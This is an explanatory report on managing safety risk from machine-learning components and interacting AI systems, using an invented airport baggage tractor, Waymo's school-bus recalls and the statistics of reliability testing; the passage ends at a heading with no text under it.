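# Managing safety risk from uncertain machine-learning components and from interactions between AI systems

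## How safety risk is managed, and what machine learning changes

Safety engineering aims to keep systems such as aircraft, railways, chemical plants and industrial robots from hurting people. Engineers can rarely make a system harmless, so they identify the ways it could do harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system once it is in use. In this field, a *hazard* is a system state that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable, so a car sliding on ice is a hazard whether or not it hits anything. *Safety risk* is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and *residual risk* is the safety risk that remains after all reduction measures.

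Machine learning makes this practice harder in two ways. First, a *learned component*, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, makes statistical errors that are hard to predict individually. Second, several AI systems that share an operation can create an *interaction hazard*, which arises from how they act on one another even when each works as specified.

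As an invented example, a self-driving tractor pulls baggage carts between an airport terminal and parked aircraft. All figures given for it are also invented. Its camera detector was trained on labelled images to find people. Its emergency brake, from a different supplier, has its own learned classifier that determines whether the tractor should stop for an object ahead. A fleet scheduler, which learns travel times from past trips, assigns each tractor its next destination.

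The tractor meets a person in its path 0.1 times an hour, or once in ten hours. The detector misses 1 such person in 10,000. With no other protection, the tractor therefore drives at an undetected person

0.1 × 1/10,000 = 0.00001 times an hour,

which is once in 100,000 hours, or a little over eleven years of driving without a pause. The target is 0.0000001 times an hour, once in ten million hours. A detector that finds 9,999 people out of 10,000 is thus a hundred times too weak for the job on its own, and the emergency brake is there to make up the difference.

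### The process, step by step

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) breaks safety risk management into eight steps, from hazard analysis to certification. This section regroups them into six tasks and puts the definition of the system first.

The team begins by defining the system and its intended use. This includes the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which engineers have designed the system to work and shown that it does. For the tractor, these might be the service roads of one airport, up to a certain speed, in certain weather. The system's boundary matters because if the team defines the system as a single tractor, the scheduler counts as part of the surroundings and nobody analyses it.

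Next the team identifies hazards, such as the tractor driving at a person whom the detector has not found. This is not yet an accident, since the person may step aside. Engineers have several methods for finding hazards. They can use failure mode and effects analysis to work out how each part can fail and what follows, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find unsafe commands and missing feedback between controllers.

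The team then rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the governing rule in its 2024 concept paper on machine-learning applications, which is that the more severe a failure's effect, the less probable the failure must be. The target has seven decimal places because a tractor may occasionally bump an empty cart but must almost never run over a baggage loader.

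The team then reduces the risk. The surest measure is to remove the hazard altogether, for instance by putting a fence between the road and the people on foot. Where that is impractical, the team adds safeguards such as the emergency brake and trains the people who work nearby. For each measure, the team writes a safety requirement and decides how to test it. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that they built the thing as specified, from *validation*, which checks that it serves its purpose. A brake can pass verification but fail validation if the specification didn't account for people crouching.

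An authorized person then judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. They usually base this judgment on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Finally, the operator monitors the system in service for wear and to check whether the assumptions of the analysis still hold. One such assumption is the rate of 0.1 encounters an hour. If the airport moves a staff entrance and people cross the road twice as often, the tractor will drive at undetected people twice as often, even though the tractor has not changed.

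### Random failures and systematic faults

Engineers long ago settled how to fit hardware and software into this process, and they treat the two differently.

Hardware fails at random. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but the manufacturer can measure how often this happens across thousands of valves, and analysts use that rate as a probability. EASA concedes that the data are often too imprecise for accurate estimates, so analysts have to allow for the uncertainty in a way that does not compromise safety. Fitting a second valve as a backup greatly reduces the risk if the two fail independently, because the probability that both fail is then the product of two small numbers. But a bad batch of seals can make both fail at once. When such a *common-cause failure*, the failure of several components for one shared reason, is possible, the product is far too low an estimate.

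Software does not wear out. A faulty program gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur, in every copy in the fleet. Aviation analysts therefore do not quantify the reliability of the software itself. They assign a level of rigour to its development and reason that working to that level makes a dangerous error unlikely enough. The probability calculation then covers only the program's inputs and the computer that runs it. Designers rely on the system's architecture to protect against any remaining errors, and they search separately for faults that could affect several channels at once.

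Much of that rigour comes from keeping track of written requirements. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), UK Ministry of Defence directive JSP 936, describes the traditional chain. It starts with a requirement on the whole system, such as that the tractor shall stop before it reaches a person. The next level is a requirement on what the software must do, such as reporting every person on the road ahead, and the level below that is a requirement on how the software will do it. The code and its tests follow. An auditor can trace a line of code back to the reason for it, or trace a requirement to the test that checks it.

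### Why a learned component fits neither treatment

Once trained, the tractor's detector is in one sense like any other program. It runs on an ordinary computer and normally gives the same answer for the same image, so one might expect the methods for software to apply to it too.

Machine learning often breaks the chain of requirements. For example, developers don't write down how to recognise a person. They collect images, mark the people in them, and let a training algorithm adjust a very large set of numbers until the outputs match the marks. According to the MOD, traceability is often lost, in both directions, at the level where requirements would describe how the software achieves its task. The National Academies describe the training examples as the specification of a learned component. This specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every camera image in combination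 with every reading from the other sensors. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their two labels. It is easy to picture a value between two temperature readings, but far from clear what lies between two photographs. Where traceability is lost, the MOD requires developers to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the written requirement above them, which shifts much of the burden of proof from the code to the data.

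A learned component can also be expected to make errors inside its ODD. Paragraph 74 of JSP 936 says that AI, like traditional software, cannot be expected to be reliable outside the conditions for which it was designed, and that there is no guarantee of error-free behaviour inside them either. The National Academies give several reasons. Rain, darkness or distance can make an image ambiguous. The training data may have gaps or labelling mistakes, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. A component can also learn to rely on an accidental clue. For example, one system that had to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. They conclude that perception systems built by machine learning will never be perfect and that the rest of the design has to allow for this.

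A hardware engineer might answer that imperfection is nothing new, and that 1 miss in 10,000 can go into the arithmetic just as the failure rate of a valve does. The calculation for the tractor did precisely that. The trouble lies in what the number averages over. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, starts from the quantity that training usually minimises, the *empirical risk*:

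R = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here m is the number of training examples, h(xᵢ) is the component's output for example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and L is a penalty for the difference between them. The formula averages these penalties, so the result does not show where the errors occur.

Suppose one detector misses 1 in 10,000 people at random, while another misses only people who crouch, who make up 1 in 10,000 encounters. The two detectors have the same average error rate. But the first will almost certainly detect a mechanic crouching beside a cart wheel, while the second will miss him every time, even if a different tractor comes along, because that tractor runs the same software. The average error rate therefore behaves like a hardware failure rate, which testing can estimate, but the individual error behaves like a software fault, which repeats.

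The average error rate can also change even if nobody modifies the component. If a new loading procedure makes people crouch more often, the second detector's error rate rises with the share of people crouching. This is one form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a component receives in use and those it was trained and tested on. The National Academies give the example of medical imaging systems that are trained on data from a university hospital and then used in a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

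Where a safety assessment is quantitative, EASA's concept paper still calls for performance measurements that give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure occurs. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Discussions of uncertainty in learned components usually rely on a distinction from the study of probability. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness or noise in the situation itself, and more training data does not remove it. For example, a camera cannot show whether a worker hidden behind a stack of suitcases is about to step into the road, and training the detector on another million images would not change that. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or analysis could reduce. If all the training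 images date from summer, the detector cannot have learned what a loader looks like in a hooded winter coat, and adding winter images would probably fix this.

Distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful because the remedies differ. A team can reduce epistemic uncertainty by collecting data, but for aleatoric uncertainty it needs a better sensor, or a tractor that slows down beside stacked suitcases. The National Academies want developers to divide a classifier's error rate between the two, and they suggest checking whether accuracy still rises as the training set grows. If it does, more data will help. EASA expects applicants to list and classify the sources of uncertainty that affect the component. Its rules for data and training are meant to deal with the epistemic sources. Applicants must keep aleatoric uncertainty as low as is practical and assess its effect on the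 whole system.

Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be cleanly separated is disputed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the usual two categories leave something out. An example is a coin that has already been tossed and is hidden under a lid. The result is settled, so no randomness remains. Ordinary operation never lifts the lid, so no amount of operating data reveals the result, but one look under the lid would. In the paper's construction, the uncertainty stays at log 2, the amount in one fair coin toss, however much ordinary data arrives. Whether an uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on how information is gathered, so another year of test drives would not help a team resolve an uncertainty of this sort.

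Experiments give mixed evidence on whether methods can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The method in *JUCAL* (2026) estimates both kinds for classifiers. With more training data, its epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets in one version and on five of the six in another, while its aleatoric estimate usually showed no such trend, as the textbook distinction predicts. But *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites results in which aleatoric estimators were about as good as epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar inputs, and epistemic estimators were about as good as aleatoric ones at predicting noise in human labels. These findings are compatible, because an epistemic estimate may shrink with more data, as it should, and still be a poor guide to which kind of uncertainty affects a given image. Researchers also disagree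 on what the estimates should measure. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, find no universally accepted definition of the two kinds, and they have released 13 datasets with known true uncertainty so that others can test the methods.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue that common methods overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they leave out the model's own bias. This is the most troubling claim for safety work, because a team that trusted these estimates would conclude that it had reached the limit set by noise when it actually lacked data. The distinction still seems useful for asking what would help, but estimates of how much of each kind is present in a particular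 image deserve much less trust.

### Safety as the reduction of two things

Varshney, then at IBM's Watson research center, built a definition of safety on this distinction. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity, in some human sense, exceeds a threshold. *Risk* is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known, which is close to the engineer's combination of likelihood and severity. *Uncertainty* means that the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. He proposes defining safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. He includes uncertainty because harm often occurs in rare or unexpected conditions, for which nobody has good probabilities.

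Varshney argues that ordinary training deals only with the risk. It assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases the system will handle, which may be false. Even when it is true, some regions of the input space are so sparse that the training set has no examples from them. The component's output there depends on the learning algorithm's built-in biases, not on evidence. The crouching mechanic may well be in such a region. Varshney adds that a deployed system handles a finite number of cases, so the harm it does can be much larger than the expected harm. He also argues that the penalty L measures prediction error, not injury, so the standard formula can penalize mistaking a suitcase for a person as heavily as mistaking a person for a suitcase.

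He also sketches what it would mean to train against the unknown. Let θ stand for whatever the developer does not know, such as the share of people who crouch. Let R(h, θ) be the risk of a component h if θ is the truth, and R*(θ) the risk of the best component that one could have built had one known θ. The developer then looks for the h that makes

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

as small as possible. In words, the developer picks the component whose worst shortfall, over all the values that θ might take, is least bad. This counts against the detector that misses everyone who crouches, because its shortfall becomes enormous if crouching turns out to be common. The price may be a somewhat worse average on the familiar data.

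Varshney does not ask for this in every application. A web portal that chooses which news story to show first can learn from billions of clicks, and its mistakes hurt nobody, so good average performance is enough. It is not enough in medical diagnosis or prison sentencing, where mistakes can harm people, and the same is true of a tractor driving among pedestrians.

Some decision theorists, as Varshney acknowledges, hold that probability can express every sort of uncertainty. If they are right, there is only one quantity to reduce. A more practical objection is that the definition includes no rule for making trade-offs. Varshney recommends leaving out input features with no causal link to the outcome. He accepts that this can reduce accuracy on familiar data and counts the result as a gain in safety, but he does not say how much accuracy a designer should give up for it. The definition is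 still useful because it requires the tractor's developers to defend both the figure of 1 in 10,000 and their belief that it will still be true next winter.

### Two duties

Anyone responsible for a system like the tractor has two duties that ordinary software did not impose in the same form. One is to protect people from a component that its own makers may never fully understand. EASA's section on risk mitigation assumes that the "AI black box" may not always be opened far enough, leaving some residual risk. It suggests monitoring the component's output in real time and switching to a traditional backup when the output cannot be relied on. A function that makes this check during operation is a *runtime monitor*. The simpler or safer behaviour the system switches to is a *fallback*, which for the tractor might be a slow stop. Under the concept paper, which EASA does not present as definitive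 guidance, such protection can cover gaps in explaining or assuring the learned component, but it cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

The other duty concerns the systems around the component. Paragraph 82 of JSP 936 notes that AI-based systems will become more interconnected, and that the potential for "inter-system emergent effects and cascaded failures must be considered". The MOD uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The paragraph prescribes no method. For the tractor, the duty means looking at the detector, the brake and the scheduler together, although different companies may have built and tested them. Each time the brake stops a tractor, the trip takes longer, and the scheduler learns from the longer travel time. Testing the brake alone would not reveal how this changes the scheduler's behaviour, and neither would testing the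 scheduler on old travel times.

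## Finding the hazards that a learned component's errors can cause

When the tractor's detector misses a person, the error may not create a hazard. If the tractor is parked with its brakes on, the error has no effect. If the tractor is moving towards the person, the planning software receives data showing an empty road, and the hazard begins when the tractor keeps its speed.

To find the hazard an error can cause, an analyst traces the wrong output through the rest of the system and works out how the vehicle will move and who could be near it. Engineers have several established methods for this, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

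### Starting from the component

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with one component, lists the ways it can fail, and works out how each failure affects the next part up and then the whole vehicle. For the tractor's detector, the list might include missing a person, reporting a person who is not there, and placing a person at the wrong distance. The analyst usually also records each failure's likely cause, its severity and how anyone would notice it.

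FMEA is good for tracing the consequences of failures but less helpful for listing the failures themselves. Anyone who knows valves can quickly say that one may stick open, stick shut or leak. But a detector can overlook the crouching mechanic while running exactly as built, and to call that a failure, the analyst needs a written statement of what it should have done. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) repeats a point from earlier work that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write such a specification. FMEA also considers only failures, usually one at a time, so an analyst who uses nothing else will overlook the harm that can follow from a correct output.

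### Starting from the intended output

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the process industries. A team writes down the intended flow in a pipe, applies a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "no", "more", "reverse", "late" and "other than", and considers what each deviation would lead to. Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe a recent trend of applying HAZOP to systems with learned components. They see great potential in this, but also new technical difficulties.

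The detector should report each person on the road ahead, at the right position and in time for the tractor to stop. Under the guide word "no", it misses a person. Under "late", it reports a person too late, and under "other than", it reports a person as luggage. Under "more", it reports a person where there is only a shadow, so the tractor brakes hard unnecessarily and the tractor behind may run into its carts. Under "part of", it might report only the head and shoulders visible above a cart. If the software estimates distance from apparent size, it will then place the person further away than they are.

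The guide words make it hard for a team to skip a whole type of error, but they fit awkwardly with a component that produces a new output for every camera frame. Missing a person in one frame does no harm if the component detects him in the next, so the team must decide how long he has to go undetected before the error counts as "no". A label that keeps changing is also easy to overlook. This happened in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where the test car reclassified the pedestrian several times before it hit her. The guide words describe how an output is wrong but not when it will be wrong, so a team can write "person reported as luggage" without thinking of the loader who carries a suitcase in front of his chest.

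### Starting from the conditions

ISO 21448, a 2022 road-vehicle standard, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit in a brake controller. In ISO 21448, hazardous behaviour occurs when a *triggering condition*, a feature of the situation, exposes a weakness in a function's specification or performance. In an example from Smith and colleagues that fits this pattern, a detector overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothes against an equally dark background in poor visibility, and the car does not brake. The detector may have had this weakness at low contrast for years without consequence.

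Analysts can start from a known weakness and look for conditions that would expose it. If a vehicle's camera performs poorly at low contrast, for example, they might consider dusk, wet asphalt and dark jackets. They can also start from the situations the vehicle will meet and identify those in which its camera would perform poorly. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends that risk analyses include the reasonably predictable behaviour of whatever the AI interacts with, whether friendly or hostile, and cases where the system leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

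This search supplies the circumstances that guide words leave out. But it depends on the analysts' imagination and experience, and it can miss conditions that are hazardous only in combination.

### Correct outputs that lead to harm

The methods so far mostly look for errors in the output. Smith and colleagues treat accuracy and safety separately and define three limits. An output is accurate if it is close enough to the true value, failed if it is so far off that it violates the component's requirement, and unsafe if it crosses a safety threshold, which engineers derive from the state of the whole system. An output can therefore be inaccurate but safe, or accurate but unsafe.

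Suppose the detector places a mechanic one metre further away than he is. The error is harmless if he is at the far end of a service road, because the tractor has plenty of room to stop. But if he is only just beyond the tractor's stopping distance, the same error can cause the tractor to hit him.

A learned component can also contribute to a hazard when its measurements are correct. For example, a car may keep its lane by measuring its distance from the lane markings. If the old markings are still faintly visible after roadworks and the component correctly measures the distance to those instead, the car drifts into the neighbouring lane.

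Smith and colleagues call the ways in which an output can contribute to a hazard *hazard contribution modes*. They sort them by whether the output was accurate or in error, and by whether the team could have expected it from validation:

- *Expected and accurate:* the car follows the old lane markings.
- *Expected with error:* small sensor errors add up, so the lane boundary seems further away than it is and the car steers across it.
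- *Unexpected and accurate:* a drone has learned by trial and reward that banking left avoids collisions. It does so when another aircraft appears head-on at short range, where the rules of the air require both to bank right, and the two turn into each other's path.
- *Unexpected with error:* the detector overlooks the pedestrian in dark clothes.

Sorting modes into expected and unexpected should help a team choose remedies. For expected modes, the team can mostly rely on prevention, for example by adding the known hazardous conditions to the training data or penalising them during training. For unexpected modes, it needs to rely more on checks during operation and backups elsewhere in the system.

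Smith and colleagues support this with examples rather than trials on a working system, and they do not claim that the scheme is complete. The line between expected and unexpected also depends on what the team tested. Once somebody adds head-on encounters to the validation set, the drone's left turn is no longer unexpected. The distinction between accuracy and safety is more useful. Smith and colleagues intend the modes for use alongside FMEA, so that the analyst also checks, for every output, whether it could be correct and still lead to harm in some state of the vehicle.

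### The tractor's detector, worked through

The methods work best together. In the table below, the errors come from guide words, the second column comes from the search for triggering conditions, and the effects come from FMEA. The last row comes from looking for correct outputs that are still hazardous. A *derived requirement* comes from the design or its analysis rather than from the customer's original request.

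| Detector's error | Triggering condition | Effect on the tractor | Hazard | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | Mechanic crouches beside a cart wheel | Keeps its speed | Tractor drives at a person it has not detected | Detector meets a separate miss-rate limit for crouching people |
| Late detection | Loader steps out from behind stacked suitcases | Brakes too late | Person is closer than the stopping distance | Tractor slows beside anything that could hide a person |
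| Person classed as luggage | Loader carries a suitcase in front of his chest | Passes with the narrow gap allowed for luggage | Tractor passes close to a person who may step sideways | Planner treats luggage on the road as able to move |
| None | Person stands in the road just beyond a fire lane | Stops with its carts across the lane | Fire engines cannot get through | Tractor enters the fire lane only if there is room to clear it |

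Only the first requirement applies to the detector. It needs a separate limit because an average miss rate can hide a high miss rate for such a group. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, also call for requirements in a form that supports the development of a learned component. For example, "find people crouching beside carts, by day and under floodlights" is more useful than "find people reliably" because a developer can tell from it which images to collect and test.

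For the late detection, a better detector helps only up to a point. The distance the tractor needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay between the person coming into view and the brakes acting, and a is the deceleration. If a stack of suitcases hides people until they are a distance d ahead of the tractor, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

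Even if a perfect detector and a brake that engages instantly reduced t to zero, the highest safe speed would be √(2ad). Above that speed, the tractor would hit a person who steps out and stands still, so the requirement has to limit the tractor's speed.

### Faults in the data, and the way back up

A detector may overlook crouching mechanics because its training set contained hardly any. Lists of machine-learning failures sometimes put such data faults beside the component's own errors. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Pai (2019) questioned one such list because some entries described the component, while others described steps in its development and so were possible causes of the first kind. The distinction is useful because a wrong label does harm only if training on it changes the detector's behaviour and the detector then misses, for example, a mechanic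 crouching in the road.

Several data faults can cause the same miss. The data may be sparse, with too few crouching people for the detector to learn from. The data may also be mislabelled. If the labellers left out people half hidden by carts, training would have penalised the detector each time it correctly found one. Or the data may be unrepresentative, for instance if the images came from a camera on a car's roof while the tractor's camera sits much lower.

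The UK Ministry of Defence sets out four properties that data should have, which an analyst can use to look for such faults. Data should be relevant to the intended behaviour in the ODD, complete across the possible inputs, balanced, and accurate. Accuracy includes using sensors like those on the real system. Completeness takes real-world proportions into account, but balance may require developers to include rare cases more often than they occur in the real world. If people crouch in 1 encounter in 10,000, a training set of 100,000 encounters in true proportion contains about ten with crouching people, which is probably too few.

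Paragraph 141 of JSP 936 requires a team to analyse the hazards that using AI introduces. For machine learning, the analysis should cover data failure modes. Paragraph 142 requires the team to pass any new hazard back to the system-level safety process, which deals with it through derived requirements.

In the tractor example, the data team might count its images and find almost no crouching people. The component analyst works out that the detector may miss a crouching mechanic and that the tractor would then drive at them. Neither the data team nor the analyst can order a fence or a lower speed limit, so they report the hazard to the team responsible for the whole tractor. That team asks the data team for more images and the planner's developers for a speed limit beside parked carts, and attaches a test to each request. If the data team had collected more images without reporting the hazard,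 the safety case would still rest on an analysis that never considered crouching, and nobody would have thought of the speed limit.

### A recall over school buses

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, had to trace such a path after its cars were already on the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes what happened. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out.

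Waymo did not specify whether the predictor was a learned component, but the analysis would follow the same steps if it was. An FMEA of the predictor would have found the hazard only if the analyst had traced the predictor's output to the older feature, which had not caused this behaviour before. A HAZOP team might have found it by applying the guide word "other than" to the prediction and considering what would happen if the predictor mistook a bus loading children for a bus waiting for the car to move.

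Field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then went past. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. With the new software, a car no longer prioritises keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. This is a derived requirement on the whole vehicle, and it should protect children even when the prediction is wrong.

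Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 passings in the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some cars may not yet have had the new software, so this count alone does not prove that the fix failed. Later events are stronger evidence that the fix did not cover everything. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA has since opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents came after the remedy. NHTSA has not yet determined their causes. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

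At least one of the later incidents happened differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This hazard would not appear in a table of detector errors, because it arose from a person's wrong answer after the car had stopped.

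Missing data may have contributed to some of the incidents in which Waymo vehicles failed to stop for school buses, but nobody has shown this. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo and the school district met in December to review the collection of data on light patterns and conditions around the buses.

### What an incomplete list is worth

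Nobody can list every triggering condition, and a critic may reasonably doubt whether a partial list is worth the effort. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, dusk and dark clothing, form only 190 pairs but more than a million combinations, and a real road has far more conditions. New ones keep turning up in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road. Another NHTSA recall notice covers cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed.

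The objection rules out any claim that a vehicle is safe because it handles everything on the list, but users of ISO 21448 do not have to make that claim. They classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. They reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, then must show through testing and other evidence that the risk from unknown hazardous ones is acceptably small. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise requires developers to demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the ODD.

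A partial list is also more useful if engineers base their safeguards on effects. A detector might find someone too late for more reasons than engineers can list, but the effect is always that the tractor is too close to a person and moving too fast. A low speed limit around parked aircraft reduces that danger even when nobody listed the reason. Waymo's interim measures worked in a similar way. NHTSA records that the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while a permanent remedy for the flooding problem was still in development. After the construction-zone problem, Waymo restricted freeway driving. Such measures reduce service somewhat, and engineers can apply them only to effects they have recognised; a low speed limit, for example, would not have corrected the remote assistant's answer.

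### Recording what the analysts do not know

Sometimes a team member has half noticed a missing condition. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, imagine a safety meeting before a flight trial. The operators wonder whether some equipment will work in a certain flight profile, but nobody has the specification and the managers never follow up on the question. A junior engineer suspects that the pilot will be overloaded but isn't sure it matters and says nothing.

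Their method records such doubts. They reviewed the literature on more than 30 safety-related topics and built a checklist of causes under six headings: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. The analyst takes two things in the system, such as an engineer and a repair task, and uses the checklist to look for ways one could affect the other, such as a lack of expertise. The analyst adds definite dangers directly to the hazard analysis and keeps plausible but uncertain ones on record until someone has the information to settle them, even if that takes until the system is in service. The method adds these steps to an existing analysis such as FMEA or STPA.

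Leong and colleagues tried it on a published worked example about braking an aircraft on the runway and found three links that were not obvious in the original. The pilot might be distracted, and water on the runway might keep the automatic brake's sensor from detecting touchdown. Both went into the hazard analysis. The third was a doubt about whether ground crews had enough training for bad-weather emergencies, which nobody could settle at the design stage. It would stay open until someone confirmed that the crews followed a recognised training programme, or found that their emergency procedure differed from the pilot's. For the tractor, a similar entry might be whether the night-shift loaders wear reflective vests, with the name of the person who can find out.

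This shows that the method can be applied, but not that it makes systems safer, because Leong and colleagues did not compare teams that used it with teams that did not. They warn against relying too heavily on the checklist, which they do not claim is complete, and they leave open how well the method would work for large systems. Two things with six headings each allow 36 links between them, and the five in the aircraft example allow 360, not counting the many causes under each heading. Leong and colleagues suggest automating part of the record-keeping and judging the method by how many safety-critical links it finds and how many extra steps it takes.

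## Estimating how often a learned component will fail

A hazard analysis can show that a missed person matters, but not how often the tractor's detector will miss one. The figure of 1 in 10,000 used so far has been taken as given. To support it, the team would test the detector on people in the tractor's path, either live or in recordings, and count the misses.

### What a test without failures supports

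Suppose the detector misses each person with probability p, and that the encounters are *independent*, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that it finds everyone in n encounters is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long run without a miss is unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies

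n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,

and because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, the limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

After n encounters without a miss, the team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the detector's miss rate is below 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The tractor meets a person once every ten hours, so the test would take about 300,000 operating hours, or 34 years of nonstop driving.

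The 95% confidence means that a detector worse than the limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty. This is not the same as a 95% probability that a detector that passed is good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the detector was to be good before the test.

Good detectors can also fail this test. One that misses exactly 1 person in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. For a 90% chance of passing, it would have to miss only about 1 in 285,000. The team can decide in advance to tolerate one miss, but the test then needs about 47,000 encounters.

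### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

The team could test the whole tractor, instead of just the detector, against the tractor's target of 0.0000001 dangerous events an hour. By the same rule, that would take about 30 million hours without such an event, or 34 years for a fleet of 100 tractors running day and night.

Butler and Finelli made this argument for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour "ultrareliability", and the tractor's target is exactly 10⁻⁷ an hour.

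A developer can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but reaching a very low failure rate this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which six stages of repair reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

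Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults causing the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to rule that out is another long run without failure. This problem is probably worse for a detector, because retraining changes weights throughout the network and the new version may miss people the old one found.

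They also put the limit in a form that is easy to remember. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A component that has run for a thousand hours without failing thus has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. To establish the same chance for a billion hours, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

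The standard calculation for cars comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

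These calculations assume that testing runs no faster than use. Butler and Finelli accept that the problem doesn't arise for a system whose inputs are rare and quick to test. If inputs arrive once a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the million years of testing fall to 16 days. This partly applies to the tractor's detector, since a computer could replay 30,000 recorded encounters in a few days, but someone still has to collect those encounters or build a simulator that produces realistic ones.

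Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt was now whether the test equipment and its verdicts could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, that other writers had attributed to them. The lowest failure probability a team can claim depends on the system and on the evidence the team can collect about it.

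According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, still recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest safety level. It also includes a warning that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### What robotaxi fleets have added

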